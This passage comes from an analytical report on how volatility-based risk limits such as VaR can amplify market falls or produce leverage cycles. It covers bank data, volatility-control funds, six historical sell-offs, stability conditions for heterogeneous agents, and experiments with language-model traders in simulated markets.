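Lillo and colleagues checked their result with the Chaos Decision Tree Algorithm, which does not assume the leverage rule. The algorithm first tests whether a series differs from randomly reshuffled versions of itself. If it does not, the algorithm classifies the series as random. Otherwise, it removes noise and classifies the series as periodic or chaotic. It classified 64% of the banks as random, 12% as periodic and 23% as chaotic. The chaotic share rose from 18% among the smallest fifth of banks to 29% among the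 largest fifth.

They also ran the algorithm on simulated series of the same length, whose nature they knew. The table compares these results with those for the banks. The simulated series have two resets per observation, the most common case in the data, and the ranges cover three noise levels.

| Series of 59 observations | Random | Periodic | Chaotic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, chaos impossible | 84–97% | about 1% | 3–15% |
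| Simulated, chaos possible | 76–87% | 1–2% | 12–22% |
| Banks, chaos impossible by the networks' estimate | 73% | 10% | 17% |
| Banks, chaos possible by the networks' estimate | 46% | 20% | 33% |

The algorithm misses most of the chaos in series this short and sometimes detects chaos where there is none. In the noisiest simulations, it labels 15% of the series chaotic when chaos is impossible and 22% when it is possible, a difference too small to classify an individual bank.

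The two methods partly agree, since the algorithm finds chaos twice as often among banks where the networks' estimates allow it as among the others. But for 648 of the 824 banks that the algorithm labels chaotic, the leverage rule cannot produce chaos at the estimated settings. Leverage is also periodic far more often in real banks than in the simulated series. Something other than the leverage rule seems to make real banks' leverage regular, possibly seasonal patterns in deposits and lending.

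The link between bank size and chaos is the most suggestive finding, since large banks are the ones that trade actively and can move prices. But noise could also produce this link. In the simulations, the share of false alarms rises fivefold as noise increases, so a difference in noise between large and small banks would look like a difference in chaos.

Longer records would help the algorithm detect chaos, but they would also produce more false positives. With 1,180 observations (295 years of quarterly data), one reset per observation and little noise, the algorithm labels every simulated series chaotic where chaos is possible. It also labels about a third of the series chaotic where chaos is impossible, up from 9% with 59 observations.

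None of this tests the slow cycle in the model with a fund. Lillo and colleagues look for chaos from one reset to the next, which is every month or six weeks. A cycle of 10 to 15 years would occur about once in their data.

Later work on the leverage rule has been mostly mathematical. In *Unimodal maps perturbed by heteroscedastic noise*, Lillo, Livieri and colleagues (2023) let the scaling of leverage vary with leverage and prove that, with noise, extreme values do not come in clusters. *Filtering and Statistical Properties of Unimodal Maps Perturbed by Heteroscedastic Noises* (2024) again models a single representative bank. Ioffredi and colleagues allow banks to differ, but they rely on proofs and simulations. Samiri's data on US intermediaries cover four decades, long enough for three or four slow cycles, but the weak correlation between leverage and GDP does not show that such cycles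 occurred or that VaR limits caused them.

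## Where do automated traders already work under such limits, and what happened when markets fell?

Some automated funds, which manage hundreds of billions of dollars, set their holdings by a volatility formula and follow it more literally than any bank did. AI agents that trade without a person's approval are still rare at large regulated firms, and nobody knows their share of trading. In several sell-offs since 2007, forced trades moved prices further than the news seems to explain, but limits based on recent volatility caused only some of those trades.

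### Funds that follow a volatility formula

A volatility-control fund chooses a volatility for its whole portfolio, say 10% a year, and divides that by its estimate of the stock market's volatility to get the share of its money to put into stocks. If it estimates 20%, it holds half in stocks and the rest in cash or bonds. This is the target-leverage formula, with the chosen volatility in place of 1/z.

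Banks estimate that volatility-control funds hold between 300 and 500 billion dollars, according to HedgeCo.Net's *Volatility-Control Funds Neared Record Equity Exposure, Raising Selloff Risk* (2026), which relays a Reuters report of 1 October. After months of calm, their allocation to stocks was higher than 98% of the time since 2010. Barclays considered a typical fund with a 10% volatility target and about 88% of its money in stocks. If markets became calmer, these funds might buy another 25 billion dollars of stocks. In a mildly bearish scenario, their allocation would drop below 40% and they would sell more than 100 billion dollars of stocks.

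An allocation of 88% implies an estimated volatility of 11.4% a year, or 0.7% a day. An allocation of 40% implies 25% a year, or 1.6% a day. With a daily ω of 0.94, a single fall of 5.8% would raise the estimate from 11.4% to 25% overnight, and daily moves of 2% would do so in about three weeks.

Trend-following funds buy what has been rising and sell what has been falling, and they usually shrink their positions when volatility rises. HedgeCo.Net cites a UBS estimate from late August that they would sell five times as much in a large fall as they would buy in an equally large rise. Risk-parity funds divide risk evenly among stocks, bonds and commodities, so they too hold less of whatever has become volatile. Estimates from before the pandemic put their total size in the low hundreds of billions of dollars, but the figure is uncertain because there is no agreed list of these funds.

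Margin systems affect many more traders. A clearing house stands between the buyer and seller of a futures contract and takes a deposit, called initial margin, from both. It usually sets the deposit with a model similar to VaR, based on past price moves. When the model's estimate rises, a trader must add cash or cut the position, even if the trader's own risk department is not concerned.

Cryptocurrency exchanges, by contrast, use software that closes a position once the trader's remaining equity falls below a maintenance margin, usually a fixed percentage that depends on the position's size. With leverage of 10 and a maintenance margin of 1%, that happens after a price fall of about 9%, regardless of how volatile the previous week was.

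### How far could their selling push prices?

The economists Xavier Gabaix and Ralph Koijen estimated in 2021 that moving one dollar from bonds into stocks raises the value of the US stock market by about five dollars. By that estimate, selling 100 billion dollars of stocks would lower prices by 0.7% if the US market is worth roughly 70 trillion dollars. Selling everything the volatility-control funds hold would lower prices by 2% to 3%. The estimate is based on quarterly flows, so the same sales within a few hours could lower prices more.

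These funds are also far from the conditions for cycles in the one-asset rule, which require a k above 1. Selling everything they hold would lower prices by 3%, and multiplying that by their leverage of 0.88 gives a k of only about 0.03. Traders with leverage of 15 and the same effect on prices would have a k of 0.45.

A fund that doesn't borrow steadies prices until its volatility estimate changes. Suppose it has 100 dollars, 88 of them in stocks, and stocks fall by 10%. It now has 79.2 dollars in stocks out of a total of 91.2, so it buys about 1 dollar of stocks to get back to 88%. As prices fall, it sells only if the formula lowers its 88% target.

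So traders who borrow are more dangerous, and borrowing has grown. The Federal Reserve said in late 2025 that hedge fund leverage was at its highest since current tracking began more than a decade earlier (Bloomberg, *Fed Says Vulnerabilities Tied to Financial Leverage 'Notable'*, 2025). In July 2026 the Bank of England found that leverage in equity markets had increased significantly (summary by Regulation Tomorrow, 2026). Neither finding shows how much of that borrowing depends on a volatility estimate.

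### How many AI agents trade on their own?

The funds described so far run on fixed formulas. Some of the best figures on agents with learned models come from *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services*, a survey that the Bank of England and Britain's Financial Conduct Authority published in October 2026. Jakubowski (2026) reports in *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption* that most firms used AI in some way, but autonomous trading remained limited.

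*AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 based on Financial Times reporting, states that about 80% of the firms covered had deployed AI agents, but only 2% gave them a high degree of autonomy, and fewer than a tenth expected agents to execute trades within a year. It also states that JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades by itself.

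About 100 firms completed the survey, and their answers were self-reported. The survey also counted firms rather than orders or dollars, which matters more for the feedback loop. If one of the 2% were a large market maker, its agents could have more effect than those of all the other firms together. The share of trading done by AI agents is therefore unknown, as is the share of those agents that work under a VaR limit.

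Surveys elsewhere give a similar picture with looser definitions. A news report carried by Euronext quotes a survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance in which 52% of finance firms were using agentic AI. Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, said in *Agents of change*, a speech at a central bankers' forum in June 2026, that firms mostly gave it lower-risk operational tasks in trading, though that could change quickly. The law firm Burges Salmon describes a global survey in which over half of firms were experimenting with agents but only about 21% had moved beyond a pilot, so firms that report using agents may be using them very little.

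Agents with real freedom to trade are easier to find in cryptocurrency markets. Barton and colleagues followed their two fleets of agents there, though much of that trading used simulated money.

Official bodies have so far mostly issued warnings. In March 2026 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the whole financial system, judged that the risks from AI were likely to increase, "potentially rapidly", and asked for more work on AI agents in payments and markets (*Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026*, 2026). By April the Bank was running simulations that included herding, and it rejected a parliamentary committee's charge that it was waiting to see what happened, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). In November the Financial Policy Committee examined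 what could happen when many agents react to similar information. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports the committee's concern that the agents could amplify volatility and strain liquidity.

In reports cited by Gong, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators worldwide, and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, warn about correlated models and reliance on a few suppliers. The British survey gives some support to the concern about suppliers. According to 凤凰网, outside suppliers provided 53% of the AI systems that firms considered most important, and three companies accounted for 79% of the reported cloud and computing relationships.

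The International Monetary Fund's stability report of October 2024 examined trading records and found that exchange-traded funds run with AI replaced their holdings about once a month, while other actively managed stock funds took more than a year. Some of the AI funds traded even more heavily in the turmoil of March 2020. Heavy trading in a crisis is consistent with a leverage cycle, but it doesn't show that a risk limit caused the trades.

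### Six sell-offs

Past market falls are therefore evidence about older programs and human traders under limits, and not about AI agents.

| Episode | News at the time | Price move | Aftermath |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7–9 August 2007 | Losses on mortgage securities | Quantitative stock funds lost heavily while the market was mostly calm | Much of the loss reversed on 10 August |
| 5 February 2018 | Rising US wages and bond yields | S&P 500 down 4.1% in a day | New record in August |
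| February–March 2020 | The pandemic | S&P 500 down 34% in five weeks | New record in August |
| 5 August 2024 | Weak US jobs data, a Japanese rate rise | Japan's TOPIX index down 12% in a day | Most of the loss recovered that week |
| 10 October 2025 | US threat of new tariffs on China | Bitcoin down about 14% within hours | Partial rebound, then further falls |
| Autumn 2026 | Doubts about AI spending | Nasdaq Composite down 5.5% on 5 November | Still near its low in early December |

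The forced trades of February 2018 and October 2025 are the easiest to trace, and they did not depend mainly on volatility estimates. In 2018 they centred on exchange-traded products that promised a fixed multiple of the daily change in VIX futures, which are bets on expected stock volatility. A fund with 100 dollars that promises the opposite of the futures' return sells futures worth 100 dollars. If futures rise by 40%, the fund has 60 dollars left and owes futures worth 140, so it has to buy 80 dollars' worth to match the two again. A fund with 100 dollars that promises double the return also has to buy 80 dollars' worth.

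Both kinds of fund therefore bought as the VIX rose, and did so at about the same minute, after the stock market closed. One product, with almost 2 billion dollars at the start of the day, lost 96% of its value. BIS economists concluded that this mechanical buying amplified the spike in the VIX, and that dealers' hedging passed some of the pressure on to stocks. The funds had this effect just by trading to keep their exposure at a fixed multiple. Volatility-control funds also had reason to sell that week, but their sales are much harder to measure because they do not report daily trades.

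In October 2025, exchanges forcibly closed more than 19 billion dollars of leveraged cryptocurrency positions within a day, according to the data firm CoinGlass. The true figure was probably higher because some exchanges publish only part of their forced closures. A tariff threat started the fall, and fixed maintenance margins turned it into a cascade in which each forced sale pushed more traders below their margin. When some exchanges ran short of money to cover losses, they also closed profitable positions on the other side. Professional traders lost their hedges, which gave them a reason to stop quoting prices just when sellers needed buyers.

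**Shared holdings.** In August 2007 the stock market as a whole showed little sign of trouble. Many quantitative funds bought stocks that their models rated as cheap and sold short those rated as expensive, so the direction of the market hardly affected them. The economists Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo reconstructed the episode with a simple strategy of this kind. Without borrowing, it lost 6.9% in three days and regained 5.9% on the fourth. A fund borrowing as much as was then common would have lost about a quarter of its money.

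They inferred that at least one large fund had sold out quickly and that other funds with the same stocks cut back as their losses grew. The rapid rebound supports this, because bad news about the companies would not have reversed in a day. But nobody published the trades, and the first seller may have been meeting a margin call on mortgage securities or may simply have decided to take less risk.

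March 2020 is the clearest large example of limits tightening because markets had become volatile. Clearing houses around the world raised initial margin by roughly 300 billion dollars that month. Some hedge funds had bought US government bonds with borrowed money and sold futures against them, to earn the small gap between the two prices. As the gap widened and margins rose, these funds had to sell bonds, which widened the gap further.

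Hedge funds were not the main sellers, though. Foreign holders and mutual funds each sold more government bonds, mostly because they needed cash, and dealers could not absorb all the sales. The Financial Stability Board's review that November described a "dash for cash", with leveraged selling as one of several amplifiers. The spiral ended only after the Federal Reserve had bought huge amounts of government bonds. The pandemic closed much of the world economy, which is enough to explain a large fall in stocks without risk limits.

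News explains much less of the market fall on 5 August 2024. The US jobs report on the Friday before was only somewhat disappointing, and the S&P 500 fell 1.8% that day. On Monday the TOPIX fell 12%, the S&P 500 lost another 3%, and the VIX briefly rose above 60. In *The market turbulence and carry trade unwind of August 2024*, a BIS study, Aquilina, Lombardi and colleagues (2024) attribute the size of Monday's moves to leveraged positions that had grown during a long calm. Many of these were carry trades, in which investors borrow cheaply in yen and buy assets with a higher return elsewhere. Carry trades earn small, steady profits while volatility is low and lose heavily when it jumps.

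The Japanese clearing house raised initial margin on purchased stock-index futures by 60% to 80%. A trader with no spare cash would have had to cut the position by 38% to 44%, on top of any cuts to cover losses. Bitcoin and Ether fell by up to 20%, a sign that some investors were selling whatever they could to meet margin calls.

How much they sold is unclear. Speculators held about $14 billion of futures bets against the yen, which disappeared during the episode. Estimates of the wider carry trade range from $160 billion, based on currency forwards, to $500 billion, based on bank claims that include much besides the carry trade. Aquilina and colleagues estimate roughly $250 billion and think only part of it was unwound. *Hedge fund exposure to the carry trade* (BIS, 2024) found that hedge funds had become more exposed to the markets that later fell hardest, but its data end before the crash.

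Thin summer trading made matters worse. A later BIS analysis attributed much of the VIX spike to dealers who widened their quotes on options that hardly traded, so the index jumped further than investors' trades would have moved it. Any limit based on the VIX would therefore have forced sales partly because of a bad measurement. Still, currency volatility rose much less than stock volatility, trading stayed orderly, and prices recovered without official help.

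Volatility-control funds were near their fullest allocation when the latest fall began in autumn 2026. On 5 November the Nasdaq Composite dropped to about 12% below its October record, according to *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (The Next Web, November 2026). *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (Reuters, November 2026) gave ample reasons in the news: worries about financing, returns on AI spending, and whether the Democrats' midterm victory would slow data center construction.

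There are also signs of forced selling. Hedgeweek's *Quantitative funds struggle to navigate heightened equity market volatility* reports that price swings triggered further selling by systematic strategies. Hedgeweek's *Hedge funds cut equity exposure for fifth week as inflows hit $150bn* reports that hedge funds reduced their exposure for five weeks in a row while longer-term investors kept buying. But the only figure for sales by volatility-control funds is the Barclays scenario of more than 100 billion dollars, a forecast made before the fall. If they did sell that much, their selling would account for less than one percentage point of the market's decline under the five-to-one estimate.

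### A spiral is not yet a cycle

Each of these episodes looks like one turn of a spiral. Prices fell, forced trades pushed them down further, and the process stopped when the positions had been closed, other investors bought, or a central bank stepped in. In a leverage cycle, the same traders would then rebuild their positions until their own buying set up the next crash.

The first half of that pattern appears in the data. The market falls of August 2024 and autumn 2026 both followed a calm period in which leverage or stock holdings had grown, as Aymanns and Farmer's model predicts. Aquilina and colleagues also saw signs that traders were rebuilding some leveraged positions within weeks.

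The six episodes do not show the second half of a leverage cycle, in which calm lets traders build up their positions until the market crashes again. Suppose a trader with an ω of 0.94 estimated daily volatility of 1.2% before the TOPIX fell 12%. The estimate jumps to 3.2%, and the trader's target falls by 62%. If the market then becomes as calm as it was before, the estimate returns to within a tenth of its former level after about 54 trading days. A cycle driven by traders like this could produce several crashes a year, but the six episodes are months or years apart, and each coincided with an outside event. Stock markets have had other sharp falls, such as that of April 2025, but that one followed an announcement of US tariffs. A much slower cycle, such as the ten-year cycle that Aymanns and colleagues simulate, is harder to rule out, because nineteen years would contain only two.

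Testing for chaos would require a long record of traders' positions at each reset. Sudden price drops are not enough to show it, because a stable market with strong amplification also has them when the news is bad enough.

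## Does it matter how many agents there are and how alike they are?

The number of agents hardly matters. A thousand identical agents watching the same prices will trade like one large trader, so the danger depends on their total holdings, their leverage and the market's liquidity. Some differences between agents can steady the market. Resetting limits on different days helps, but using volatility windows of different lengths does not help by itself.

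### A thousand copies of one trader

The trader with assets of 429 and leverage of 43 has to sell about 180 after a 1% fall in prices. If a thousand agents with the same leverage and assets of 0.429 each replace that trader, each sells 0.18. They sell the same total, so the price falls by the same amount. The agents don't need to communicate or copy one another, and even those that start with different leverage converge if they share a memory, as in the two-bank model of Ioffredi and colleagues.

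Unlike splitting one agent up, adding a second thousand agents of the same size doubles the holdings that could be sold at once, which halves the liquidity γ. In the earlier worked example, that raises the memory the market needs from 0.10 to 0.42. The number of AI agents, or of firms that use them, is therefore a poor guide to the risk, since one program at a large fund could matter more than a hundred thousand small ones.

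Numbers do affect the noise. If each agent's orders include a random error unrelated to the others, the average error of a thousand agents is about 3% of a single agent's. Whatever the agents have in common does not average out. If the errors of any two agents have a correlation of ρ, then N agents are worth

$$\frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With ρ at 0.3, a thousand agents are worth about 3.3, and no number of additional agents would take the figure above 3.4. A large fleet's individual quirks cancel out, so it should follow the leverage rule more exactly than a single trader would.

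### Different memories do not help

Suppose the agents have different memories. The conditions below were derived for this report from the one-asset rule of Mazzarisi and colleagues, not taken from a paper. They apply to small disturbances and to agents with equally strict limits.

Recall that k compares how far the leveraged traders could push down the price by selling everything with the VaR per dollar that news alone would cause. Near the steady state, if average leverage is 1% too high, volatility is k% too high. Let x stand for one group's percentage deviation from steady-state leverage, and X for the average deviation, weighted by each group's share w of the assets. After a reset, the group's deviation is

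$$x' = \omega x - (1-\omega)\,k\,X.$$

The steady state is on the verge of failing when every group's leverage swings from one side to the other without growing or shrinking, so that x′ = −x. Solving for x gives

$$x=\frac{1-\omega}{1+\omega}\,k\,X.$$

Averaging this over the groups gives X on the left, and X then cancels. The market loses its steady state when

$$k\sum_i w_i\,\frac{1-\omega_i}{1+\omega_i} > 1.$$

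If all agents have the same memory, this becomes the earlier condition that ω must be at least (k − 1)/(k + 1). The table applies it to a market with k = 1.5, which corresponds to outside volatility of about 0.41% per period with γ at 100 and a 95% limit.

| Memories in the market | Left-hand side | Steady state |
|---|---|---|
| All 0.2 | 1.00 | Borderline |
| Half 0.1, half 0.3 | 1.02 | Lost |
| Half 0, half 0.4 | 1.07 | Lost |
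| Half 0, half 0.5 | 1.00 | Borderline |

The first three markets have the same average memory, but they are less stable when the agents' memories are more spread out. The fraction (1 − ω)/(1 + ω) falls steeply when ω is small and flattens out as ω grows, so shortening one agent's memory destabilizes the market more than lengthening another's by the same amount stabilizes it. The market split evenly between memories of 0 and 0.4 behaves like one in which every agent has a memory of 0.17.

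Suppose everyone's leverage in that mixed market starts 1% too high. At the next reset, the memoryless half overshoots to 1.5% too low and the other half to 0.5% too low, so the average is 1% too low. Over the next three resets, the average goes to 1.1% too high, 1.2% too low and 1.3% too high. If every agent had a memory of 0.2, the average would keep alternating between 1% too high and 1% too low.

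A minority of agents can be enough to break the steady state. Memoryless agents, which use only the latest period's prices, contribute k times their share of leveraged assets to the left-hand side, so once that share exceeds 1/k, the others cannot restore stability however long their memories are. This threshold is two thirds at a k of 1.5, and a quarter in the calmest market in the earlier examples, where outside volatility is 0.15% and k is 4.07. A fleet of memoryless agents holding a quarter of the leveraged assets could therefore unsettle that market even if every bank used years of data.

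A very small bank has a w near zero, so its memory adds almost nothing to the sum. This fits what Ioffredi and colleagues found for two banks of very different sizes.

### Resetting on different days

Now suppose all agents have the same memory, but only a fraction q of them, picked at random, reset their limits in each period. The others keep their old targets and continue to rebalance towards them. A small deviation in average leverage is then multiplied each period by

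$$(1-q)+q\,\bigl(\omega-(1-\omega)k\bigr).$$

At a k of 1.5 and a memory of 0.2, this multiplier is −1 when all agents reset together, which is the borderline case in the table. If half the agents reset each period, it is 0, so a small deviation disappears in one step. With no memory, the multiplier is −1.5 when all agents reset and −0.25 when half do, and the market holds its steady state as long as no more than 80% of the agents reset at once.

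Staggering resets has the same effect on the multiplier as lengthening the agents' memory to 1 − q(1 − ω) and having them all reset together. For example, memoryless agents that reset half at a time have the same multiplier as agents with a memory of 0.5 that all reset together. In both cases, part of the market is still acting on older information when new volatility arrives, so the old and new targets partly offset each other.

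The size of the benefit depends on the reset schedule. With memoryless agents, the steady state is stable up to a k of 1 if everyone resets together, 2 if two equal groups take strict turns, and 3 if a random half resets each period.

Staggered resets protect the market only if they stay staggered during turmoil. Software can check a limit after every price move, so many agents may reset early when volatility jumps. If half the agents in a fleet reset on an ordinary day, nearly all of them could reset on a bad one, and the multiplier in the memoryless example would then go from −0.25 to −1.5. Agents run by different firms, whose limits happen to update at different hours, would have the same weakness.

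### How many traders must follow a VaR limit?

Traders who keep their leverage fixed fit into the same condition. They never change their target, which is what a memory of 1 means, so they add nothing to the sum. If a share v of the leveraged holdings is under a VaR limit with memory ω and the rest has fixed leverage at the same level, the steady state fails when v exceeds

$$\frac{1+\omega}{k\,(1-\omega)}.$$

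For memoryless limits, the threshold is again two thirds of the market at a k of 1.5 and a quarter at a k of 4.07. A memory of 0.1 raises the threshold at a k of 1.5 to 81%. Below the threshold, VaR limits still amplify news, but the market returns to its steady state.

Simulated markets with many traders also become unstable when enough traders are constrained at the same time. *Impact of value-at-risk models on market stability* (Llacay and Peffer, 2017) simulates a market of fundamentalist traders, who trade on an estimate of value, and technical traders, who trade on past prices. Each trader has to cut its positions when its VaR exceeds a threshold. If enough traders do this together, their sales force others to sell too, which Llacay and Peffer call "VaR cycles". These cycles were more likely when traders estimated volatility over a short window, which agrees with the leverage rule.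 They were also more likely when the risk threshold was not too extreme, presumably because a very loose limit never binds and a very tight one leaves little to sell.

Unlike traders under the leverage rule, these traders do not always borrow as much as they are allowed. A trader well below its borrowing limit does not have to react to a small rise in volatility. Similarity then matters in a different way, because identical agents reach their limits at the same time.

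Suppose a group of agents would push the price down by 5% if they all sold. In one market, their limits bind at different price falls, spread evenly between 0 and 10%. In another, every limit binds at a 3% fall.

| Fall caused by news | Total fall, limits spread out | Total fall, limits all at 3% |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4% | 2% |
| 3% | 6% | 8% |
| 5% | 10% | 10% |

Agents with different limits amplify every fall in price, while identical agents amplify none until the price falls 3%, then sell everything. Before such a fall, the market with identical agents looks safer, but its past prices can't be used to predict how far the price would drop when they sell, and a volatility estimate based on those prices would be too low.

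### What makes AI agents alike

AI agents could resemble one another because they run on the same base model, read the same data, or use the same risk software. Xia and colleagues list similar base models and training data among the reasons agents' strategies might converge. They describe correlated exits, in which many stop-loss orders trigger together and raise volatility, as a plausible risk, but they present this as a mechanism, not as something researchers have observed.

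Shared data can lead models from different companies to similar judgments. *Fin-Bias* (2026) tests how closely language models' investment ratings match those of human analysts, with and without the analyst's rating in the text they read. Including the rating raised agreement in nearly every industry and for nearly every model, and many models' average scores were above 90%. If several firms give their agents the same analyst reports, the agents would not be independent even if they used different base models.

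Risk software gets less attention, but it affects forced selling most directly. Researchers quoted in Axios' *How artificial intelligence could upend global financial stability* (2023) expected AI to speed up the adoption of "best-of-breed" methods for measuring and managing risk, and so make fire sales more likely. If a VaR check outside the model closes positions, an agent's base model no longer affects whether it sells. Two agents built on rival models will sell together if their risk modules use the same formula, price data and reset time. The base model still determines what each agent holds before the forced sale, and the agents can only push down the same price if they hold the same asset.

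Liquidity can also disappear because agents are alike. In a simulated market that Vidler presented at a 2025 conference on autonomous agents, trading stopped altogether when the language model was even slightly averse to it. If the agents that quote prices all became cautious at once, γ would collapse, and borrowers well inside the steady region could end up outside it.

### Seeing the market the same way

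Qiu and Han (2026) argue in *Representation Homogeneity and Systemic Instability in AI-Dominated Financial Markets* that agents can look different in calm markets and still fail together. They divide an agent's decision into layers. A representation layer turns the state of the market, such as recent returns, volatility and orders, into a list of features. A readout layer weights those features to forecast the next return, and a risk rule turns the forecast into a position.

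Two agents that use the same features may forecast differently because they weight those features differently, but both will miss a signal that the features leave out. Qiu and Han call this a common blind spot. They expect it to stay hidden in normal times and appear under stress, when agents that used to disagree suddenly make the same mistake.

They support part of this with an inequality. The average distance between two agents' forecasts is at most a constant times the distance between their readout weights, plus another constant times the distance between their representations. Agents that are close in both respects must therefore make similar forecasts. But the inequality sets only a maximum, so agents with the same features and very different weights can still disagree widely. It also doesn't imply that their disagreement shrinks in a crisis, so that step is a hypothesis.

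The risk rule contains a feedback loop much like that of a VaR limit. Write r̂ for an agent's forecast, σ̂ for estimated volatility, a for the agent's aversion to risk and c for its cost of changing a position. The position it wants is

$$D^* = \frac{\hat r + c\,D_{\text{old}}}{a\,\hat\sigma^2 + c},$$

up to a fixed cap. When c is zero, halving estimated volatility quadruples the position for a given forecast, whereas a VaR limit would allow it only to double. Volatility is again a moving average, but measured around the average return, so a smooth rise in prices registers as almost no risk. Qiu and Han expect similar agents to produce such smooth trends. Positions would then grow gradually, with leverage building up out of sight, until a shock raised the estimate and all the agents cut back together.

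Their other main hypothesis is that crashes would become much more frequent once agents' representations were closer than some critical distance, even if the agents were not identical. Above that distance, differences in readout weights, risk aversion and learning speed would absorb shared errors. They propose to find the distance by simulating 15 levels of similarity and looking for a break in the frequency of crashes.

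The design uses eight versions of the market to separate the effect of representations from other influences. In each version, agents' representations, risk aversion and learning rates are each either similar or varied. A further experiment compares a group that shares its representations with one that does not, where the spread of forecasts within each group is the same to within 5%. Both groups go through a calm phase and then a series of large shocks. If the group with shared representations crashed more, forecasts made in calm markets would be a poor guide to how alike agents are in a crisis.

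Qiu and Han report no numerical results from any of these experiments. In their conclusion they assume that the critical distance exists, but the paper only describes how to look for it. All the agents in the design also share one volatility estimate with one memory, although differences in that estimate matter for the leverage rule. The experiments could therefore show whether agents that see the market differently avoid selling together, but not whether agents with different volatility windows do.

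Qiu and Han also expect that if agents' representations were similar enough, updating at random times would delay a joint sell-off but not prevent it. Staggered resets that meet the stability condition, by contrast, restore the steady state completely. Both claims can be true, because that condition applies to small deviations near a steady state, while Qiu and Han are concerned with large shocks.

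### Markets made of language models

Simulated markets test directly whether copies of a model behave alike. Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, put language models into a market in which six participants forecast a price for 50 periods. The price depends on their average forecast:

$$p=\frac{\text{average forecast}+3}{1.05}.$$

The asset pays an average dividend of 3 per period and the interest rate is 5%, so its value is 60. The price is 60 if everyone forecasts 60 and about 98 if everyone forecasts 100, so forecasts are largely self-fulfilling. In the original experiment with people, five of six groups produced a bubble, defined as a price above 300 for at least three periods in a row.

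Saxena and colleagues tested 15 models, each in markets made up of six copies of the same model. Five models formed bubbles. Seven others did not, but their forecasts were systematically biased. The remaining three, GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Flash, kept the price at or very near 60. Copies of a model made somewhat different forecasts, but the differences cancelled out. All but one of the models formed a bubble either in every run or in none.

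The next experiment put six different models into one market and ran it 50 times. Only two of the six formed bubbles when trading with their own copies, yet about half of the mixed runs had a bubble. Some runs stayed calm for 25 periods before prices rose sharply. Mixing base models therefore made the outcome harder to predict and did not reliably make the market steadier.

The reason is that a model's behaviour depends on which other models are in the market. When one copy of Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5 Mini joined five copies of a bubble-forming model, it first forecast 60 and then switched to following the trend. Gemini did this by predicting the others' forecasts. It earned an average of 536 per period, while the other five earned 388, and it made the bubbles shorter and sharper. GPT-5 Mini adapted more cautiously, earned 320 and dampened the swings. Either model would have seemed stabilising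 in a test with only its own copies.

Ouyang and Sui (2026), in *Dissecting AI Trading*, let agents trade shares instead of only forecasting. Each market had 20 copies of one of 14 models, or 12 copies each of two models. The share was always worth 14. The average squared gap between price and value was 0.001 for DeepSeek V3 but 114 for Llama 3.1 70B, a typical error of almost 11. For Llama 3.3 70B, a later version from the same family, it was 0.05. So a market of agents that share a base model can be very accurate or very inaccurate, and updating the model can change which. Markets that mixed two models often had errors between those of the two models alone, but some were about as mispriced as the worse model's market.

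Across the models, agents expected recent price changes to continue. In their forecasts of the next return, the most recent return had a weight of 0.212 and the return two rounds earlier had a weight of 0.103. The experiment did not test whether agents judged volatility in the same way, but if they did, that decline would match a memory parameter of about 0.7 per round. Agents also acted on their forecasts more consistently than human investors usually do, so when they made the same forecasting mistake, they quickly placed similar orders. Prompt instructions discouraging such biases made bubbles smaller, and instructions encouraging them made bubbles larger.

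Prompts can also make copies of the same model behave differently. Lopez-Lira (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Trade?*, ran markets of eight GPT-4o agents, with prompts that made two of them ordinary investors, two optimists, two market makers and two speculators. The agents followed their assigned strategies even when this lost them money. The share was worth 28 dollars. When trading started at 14, the price rose towards 28 within 15 rounds, but when it started at 56, the price stayed far above 28. Lopez-Lira warns that agents built on similar models might still respond in the same way to a common signal.

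Other experiments are more reassuring. *LLM Trading* (Henning, Ojha and colleagues, 2025) found that language models priced an asset close to its value in a type of market where people usually produce bubbles and crashes. The models' strategies also varied less than people's. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), language-model agents traded with a market maker and with noise traders, who buy and sell at random. For all three model families tested, the price followed the asset's value more closely as language models replaced more of the noise traders. The families differed mainly in how strongly they traded against a gap between price and value.

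So similarity among agents is harmless, or even useful, when they all push the price towards its value. The same agents would push it away from its value if a limit forced them to sell, as happens to the funds simulated by Thurner and colleagues at their leverage ceiling. The laboratory markets with language models have no such forced selling, because Ouyang and Sui prohibit borrowing, as does Lopez-Lira, and the participants in the market of Saxena and colleagues only make forecasts. These experiments show how alike the agents' opinions are, but not what the agents would do under a VaR limit.

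### Do they follow the crowd?

Herding, in the narrow sense, means ignoring one's own information to copy others. Hansen and Lee (2025) found in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, a Federal Reserve working paper, that language models do this less than people. They ran four models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 and Amazon's Nova Pro) through an experiment previously done with 32 finance professionals in London.

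In each round, an asset is worth either 0 or 100. Eight traders take turns to buy, sell or do nothing, and each sees the earlier trades and a private signal that is right 70% of the time. A trader uses its signal if it buys when the signal is good and sells when it is bad. A trader is in a cascade if it makes the same trade regardless of its signal, and it is herding if that trade also follows the majority.

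| | Language models | Professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Used the private signal, price adjusts fully to trades | 61% | 46% |
| Used the private signal, price adjusts slowly | 97% | 51% |
| In a cascade, across both versions | 0–9% | About 20% |

When the models did fall into cascades, they traded against the crowd, sometimes with poor judgement. In about two thirds of their explanations, they calculated the asset's value from their own signal and ignored what earlier trades revealed. One agent with a bad signal bought at 15.52 because it put the value at 30, although four of the six earlier traders had sold. When the price adjusted slowly, following the crowd would have been the profitable choice in more than a third of decisions, but the models never did it.

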